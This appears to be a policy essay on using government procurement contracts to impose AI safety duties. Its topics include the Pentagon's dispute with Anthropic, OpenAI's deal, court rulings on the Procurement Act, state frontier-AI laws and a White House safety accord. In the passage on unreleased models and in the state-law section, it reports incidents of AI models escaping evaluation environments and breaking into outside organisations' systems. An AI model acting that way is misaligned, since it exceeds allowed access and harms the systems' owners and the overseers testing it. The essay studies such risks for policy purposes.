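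Contractors had to replace Claude too. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts and disrupted work, and that some would have to redesign products they sold to the military. But according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department later told the court that the § 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing military software.

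The matter remained unsettled because the second designation was still in place. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may drop a model it could lawfully keep, adding to the pressure on the vendor at no cost to the government.

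### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI said it had reached a deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the company had rushed the deal.

OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" as the basic rule. Drawing on the parts of the agreement that OpenAI disclosed, Tillipman explains that the agreement addresses surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and department policies. OpenAI says the agreement locks in these laws and policies "as they exist today". If the department relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons in 2027, OpenAI could argue that the 2026 version still applied. But OpenAI has not published the full text, and the department would normally be the first to interpret it.

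Hundreds of employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some ChatGPT users began a boycott. By 2 March Altman had announced an amendment that ruled out intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the department had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

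The amendment gives OpenAI something close to one of Anthropic's two limits, but it leaves a gap for unintentional surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the result included profiles of 200 Americans, the department could say it had not intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman points out that the sentence also begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which may let the officials who apply those laws decide what the promise means. Anthropic had wanted an explicit prohibition that did not depend on the government's view of the law.

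OpenAI relies more on what it calls its safety stack. It says it provides the model only through the cloud, controls access, monitors use and runs classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests). Staff with security clearances are also involved. These controls could stop a prohibited use as it happens, whereas a contract dispute would probably come months too late.

They also seem to give OpenAI more power over a live system than Anthropic had. Anthropic delivered a fixed model that it could not access afterward, while OpenAI says it can update its classifiers during the contract. If the department had mainly feared that a vendor might block a task during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it at least as much. Tillipman thinks the department accepted the arrangement because it removed the risk of a shutdown and looked like an agreement rather than a constraint. The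 second reason is more convincing, because OpenAI had conceded that the government decides which uses are acceptable and Anthropic had not.

It is unclear which side would win if OpenAI's classifiers blocked a request that the department considered lawful. Altman told employees that he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected that another developer, probably xAI, would in effect agree to whatever the Pentagon wanted. The department already planned to put xAI's Grok on its classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. OpenAI is therefore most able to keep its controls while its models are clearly better than Grok.

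### Who held the leverage

Through ordinary bargaining, the department had already persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions during the GenAI.mil talks, before anyone mentioned a supply chain risk. In the earlier inequality, *c* is how much the vendor loses by doing what the buyer wants. It was low for these restrictions but very high for the last two. Anthropic told the court that giving up its essential limits would erode the purpose for which its founders had created it.

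The agreement was worth at most $200 million in revenue, which was not enough to outweigh that. The department therefore threatened Anthropic's business with everyone else. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the agreement's maximum value, and the department would not have had to offer Anthropic anything more.

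Anthropic still refused. Non-renewal is a weak threat when a vendor regards the limit as central to its identity, and even a much larger threat may fail. The pressure worked better on the market as a whole. OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use" on the day the department's deadline expired, and having that alternative made it easier for the department to carry out its threat against Anthropic.

Dependence on Claude limited the department in a different way. It could announce that it was leaving, but it could not manage without Claude the next day. Anthropic could therefore have threatened to withdraw immediately. Instead, it offered to help with the transition, and the government had already warned that it would compel the company if necessary. A vendor whose product the military needs in wartime may therefore be less free to leave than the military is.

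A government that wanted safety duties could use most of the same methods. For example, it could replace "any lawful use" in the January memo with "a yearly independent audit", give officials 180 days to add that requirement to every AI contract, and refuse new deployments to vendors that declined. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a secretary might be able to exclude a vendor for refusing an audit, by arguing that the department could not otherwise rule out manipulation of its systems. That argument would be much weaker if the vendor had instead refused a duty to report harm to other customers.

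Policy on surveillance changed within months, and a later government could remove the audit just as quickly. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 banned the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens and let agencies terminate suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. The ban restates a limit the government had already accepted. Agencies could use the termination power to punish a vendor for insisting on a stricter limit.

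The dispute may also make vendors less candid, just as penalising vendors for incident reports discourages them from reporting. An Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the department cited the question as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors will be more careful about publicising their disagreements with the department.

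Evaluation access would have helped both sides. Lin gave weight to the department's own tests of each Claude model because the department could use them to find a hidden change without having to trust Anthropic. In Washington, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Better tests could have strengthened the department's case for excluding Claude by finding a hidden limit, or weakened it by finding none.

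## How far purchase conditions can reach, compared with statutes and voluntary commitments

Much of the risk from a frontier model arises outside any government contract, when the developer trains the model, uses it internally and sells it to millions of other customers. An agency and a developer can agree on duties that cover all of this. But the White House needs authority from Congress to make every agency insist on such duties, and appeals courts disagree about how much Congress has given it. State laws and a voluntary accord now cover parts of a developer's business that GSA's AI clause does not.

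### The contractor vaccine mandate

In September 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14042, which required federal contractors to follow official guidance on workplace safety during the pandemic, including a rule that their employees be vaccinated against Covid-19. Agencies had to put the requirement in new contracts, and in existing ones when they extended or renewed them or exercised an option. A government would add an AI safety duty at the same points. The order also covered subcontractors at every tier.

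The vaccine mandate for federal contractors also applied to people who did no government work, such as accountants, if they shared a workplace with someone who did.

Biden relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. The Act lets the president set policies the president considers necessary to carry it out, and its stated purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, making contractors, and therefore procurement, more efficient.

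In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit accepted that the vaccine mandate for federal contractors might survive if the law required only a perceived link to efficiency. But it held that a statement of purpose grants no power. The president can only direct agencies in using powers they already have, and agencies may include restrictive conditions only as far as their own needs or another law require. The judges thought those needs concerned the features of what an agency buys, not the health of everyone who works for the seller. They also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic and political importance.

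Two other appeals courts reached the same result. The Sixth Circuit held that the Act does not let a president issue directives just to make contractors more efficient, according to Justia's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023). The Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine. Its majority distinguished rules on how employers behave, such as paid sick leave, from a rule on employees' own medical decisions, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A duty to test a model governs how the company behaves, so this objection would have much less force against it.

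Only the Ninth Circuit upheld the vaccine mandate for federal contractors, in April 2023. Mayer Brown (2023) reported that the government still did not enforce it, and Biden withdrew the executive order behind it on 9 May. In December the court vacated its own opinion because there was nothing left to decide, according to its order in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023).

### The minimum wage cases

Biden used the same Act in 2021 to raise the minimum wage for contractors' employees to $15 an hour. A Colorado rafting company challenged the rule. The company sold nothing to the government and only ran trips on federal land under permits, but the Tenth Circuit ruled against it in *Bradford v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2024).

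The court applied the D.C. Circuit's test from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), which requires a presidential order to have a sufficiently close "nexus", or link, to economy and efficiency. It found the link close enough because better pay might make staff more productive and less likely to leave, even if the rule also raised costs. The D.C. Circuit had been just as lenient in 2003, when it upheld an order requiring contractors to tell employees about their right not to join a union.

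The Tenth Circuit thought the wage rule differed from the vaccine mandate. Three administrations had used the Act to set or keep a minimum wage, while the mandate claimed a power over public health that no president had used before. The wage rule also covered only employees who worked on or in connection with federal contracts, so the government was acting as a customer choosing its suppliers. But the court accepted that a purchase condition can become regulation if it governs conduct unrelated to the government's interests as a buyer.

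Other courts split over the same wage rule. In *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel rejected the nexus test and ruled against the rule, according to Notice & Comment's *Ninth Circuit Review-Reviewed*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the rafting company's appeal in January 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Tenth Circuit Case* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot* (2025) reported that the Fifth Circuit upheld the rule in February, President Trump rescinded it in March, and the court then vacated its opinion. The disagreement remains unresolved, so a developer challenging a government-wide AI condition would much rather sue in Atlanta, where the Eleventh Circuit sits, than in Denver or Washington.

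### Testing a model the government has not bought

If the White House ordered every agency to require that AI developers let government testers examine unreleased models, the order's chances in court would depend on which models it covered.

The order would be easiest to defend if it covered only a new version the agency was about to receive. Testing it a month early helps the agency check whether the service will still work and whether its data will be safe. That meets the agency's own needs, so the condition should be valid even under the stricter reading of the Act.

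It would be harder to defend an order that covered every frontier model a developer trains, including those it never sells to the government. Under the stricter reading, a benefits office that buys a chatbot has no obvious need to know what a model in the developer's laboratory can do. There are also few frontier developers to start with, and each extra condition excludes bidders who will not accept it. The Eleventh Circuit thought such exclusions contrary to the Act's aim of full and open competition.

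The government could reasonably argue that conditions covering unreleased models meet the nexus test. A developer might use an unreleased model to write or check the code of the model that agencies use, so a fault in one could affect the other. An unreleased model could also break out of a test and attack an agency's systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three developers' disclosures of similar incidents, including four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. These risks are more closely linked to the government's costs than a notice about union rights is to productivity.

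Even the nexus test limits how far purchase conditions can reach. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit refused to let the government impose contractors' duties on a company that only insured contractors, because the link to procurement costs was too weak. A developer that supplies a model to a reseller is closer to the government's purchase than an insurer is, but it could make a similar argument about models the reseller never receives.

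An order that barred a developer from releasing a model to anyone until the government approved it would probably fail in most courts. It would control sales to other customers, which makes it close to a regulatory licence.

These limits apply mainly to a condition that the president imposes on every contract. A single agency can negotiate broader access with one developer, especially in an other transaction agreement, and a developer that signs willingly is unlikely to sue. The obstacle is then that the federal government provides only a small share of a developer's revenue.

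An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Before each option date, an agency could ask a developer whether its newest model had been through that review. Requiring the developer to answer would be much easier to defend than requiring it to take part.

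Congress could settle the legal question by forbidding agencies to exercise an option with a developer that had refused a required test. The developer's duty would then come from a general law, and the contract would add a penalty for breaking it. The Eleventh Circuit listed statutes that already use procurement for wider purposes, including one that bars agencies from contracting with companies that have criminally violated air pollution standards. It also cited § 4713, which the Department of War later used against Anthropic.

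### The argument over procurement as governance

Even where the law allows a purchase condition, scholars disagree about whether contracts are a good way to make AI policy. In *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021), Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese argued that contracts could do much of the governing of AI while few statutes dealt with it directly. But their argument mainly concerns AI that the government uses, so it gives less reason to expect contracts to control a developer's private research.

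Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger are more critical of how agencies buy. They argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that designing a machine-learning system often involves policy choices. For example, somebody has to decide how many innocent people a fraud detector may flag to catch one more cheat. If an agency buys the detector as it would buy office furniture, the vendor makes that choice without public debate. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to bring in technical experts and treat such purchases as policymaking. That would take time, and an office buying a few subscriptions could not do it alone, but GSA could do it once for all agencies.

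Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, makes a more confident case in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Developers choose training data and testing methods early, and changing them later is expensive, so a buyer that states its requirements before awarding the contract can influence the design. She recommends making legal compliance a condition of entry and giving extra marks for features such as traceability. If a bidder could win ten points out of 100 for being easy to audit, it could compare the cost of earning them with the cost of cutting its price.

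Tillipman takes the opposite view and calls the current American approach "regulation by contract". A contract binds only its parties, who usually negotiate it in private and can rewrite it within days, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did with their surveillance terms. If a party breaks the terms, the usual remedy is money, often months or years later. She adds that the overhaul of the federal purchasing rules is removing standard protections just as more depends on individual deals.

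Her objection about enforcement is strongest where a contract limits what the government may do, because the government is the first to judge whether it has complied. A safety duty limits the vendor instead. The government wants the audit or the test result, and if it gets neither, it can suspend use or decline to exercise an option.

Her objection about durability applies to both kinds of term. The public had some say in GSA's AI clause, but GSA can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Allenhöfer also accepts that only legislation can set durable, uniform standards. She sees procurement as a stopgap until such legislation passes, and afterwards as a way to set requirements too detailed for a general law. The two lawyers therefore disagree less than it first appears, since neither thinks a contract can replace a statute.

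### State laws and the White House Accord

California, New York and Illinois now have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

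The federal government has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

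| Source of the duty | Who is bound | What they report, and when | Who audits | Penalty | Does it survive if the vendor stops selling to government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | Contractors, and subcontractors that handle government data | Violations within 72 hours; weakened guardrails within seven days | The government tests the model in use; nobody audits the company | Suspended use, termination or non-renewal | No, not for new work |
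| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers earning over $500 million a year | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Yes |
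| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Enforcement under state law | Yes |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Reports to a board committee; no public deadline | An outside auditor | None | Yes, while the company chooses to comply |

The state laws cover activities that would be hard to regulate through a purchase condition. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer. These duties apply whether or not a developer has government customers.

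SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave gaps that a contract could fill. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the harm was to computer systems, so that part of the definition might not have applied. An agency could write "any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems" into its contract's incident clause. Neither statute gives government testers a general right to examine a model before release.

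The fines are small for companies of this size. At an annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Losing a large government contract could cost far more, but only if the government was prepared to end it. Fines for repeated violations can add up, and a public lawsuit by a state would hurt a developer's reputation.

#### Whether federal contracts depend on the Accord

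The terms Mascellino reports do not make any federal contract depend on signing or complying with the Accord. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that ignored it would still be eligible for GSA's discounts.

The six companies have at least set themselves dates for hiring outside auditors (by 31 December 2026) and for control standards and board reviews (in January), according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

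Auditors have pointed out that the Accord needs rules for them too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another audit firm, argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would gain from strict rules on who may audit, but FedRAMP's experience with assessors whom vendors choose and pay suggests the worry is justified.

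GSA could use its contracts to give the Accord some force. The six companies have already promised an audit, so GSA could ask to see the result without having to impose an audit itself.

> A clause could read, "At least 60 days before each option date, the Contractor shall provide the developer's latest outside audit report and state which findings the developer has corrected."

A developer that had publicly promised an audit would find this clause hard to refuse. A false answer could bring liability under the False Claims Act, a liability the Accord alone does not create. The clause would also be easier to defend in court than a new audit duty, because a buyer clearly has an interest in knowing whether its supplier's controls work. It would achieve little if the developer could choose a lenient auditor, so GSA should first decide which auditors it will accept.

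### Buying together

A government can increase its leverage by negotiating jointly with other buyers. American states already do this through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative in which one state leads negotiations for a master agreement that others then join. A safety duty in the master agreement could reach many states at once.

Suppose a secure environment for government testers would cost a developer $12 million, and each state's business brings it $2 million in profit over the contract. No state could obtain the environment alone. Seven states acting together would put $14 million at risk, so the developer should agree if it believes they would all leave. If two of them stayed regardless, only $10 million would be at risk, and the developer would do better to refuse. Each state has a reason to stay, because it could keep the model its staff like and still benefit if the others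 succeeded.

Pooling works best for duties with a large fixed cost. Once the developer has built the testing environment for one group of states, opening it to another costs little. A separate inspection for every state would lose that advantage, so the states would need to appoint one team of testers and share its results.

California could lead such a group. It is a large customer, and Governor Gavin Newsom's 2026 order on AI procurement directed state agencies to develop certifications in which vendors explain their safeguards against harms such as illegal content and bias. Certification could become a condition of renewal, and other states could accept it instead of designing their own. But a vendor's explanation of its safeguards is weaker evidence than an audit. California also has less to offer a group because it already has a separate discount on Claude.

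Federal law can also limit the purchase conditions that states set. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the policy because the state was punishing conduct that federal law already governed, rather than simply choosing suppliers. If Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, developers could use the same argument against state purchase conditions on how they train models or use them internally.

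Allenhöfer expects that if several major military buyers among allied governments adopted similar criteria, companies would apply them to all their products rather than make a separate version for each country. She compares this to the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. Companies are more likely to do this with a testing method or an incident-reporting system than with limits on use, which governments may want to set differently.

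Without signing a joint contract, the allies could agree on one set of tests and one reporting form, then each ask for them at its next renewal. Security would be harder, since a government may not want another country's testers to learn how its military uses a model. The allies could avoid much of that problem by testing the developer's standard model together and their own versions separately.
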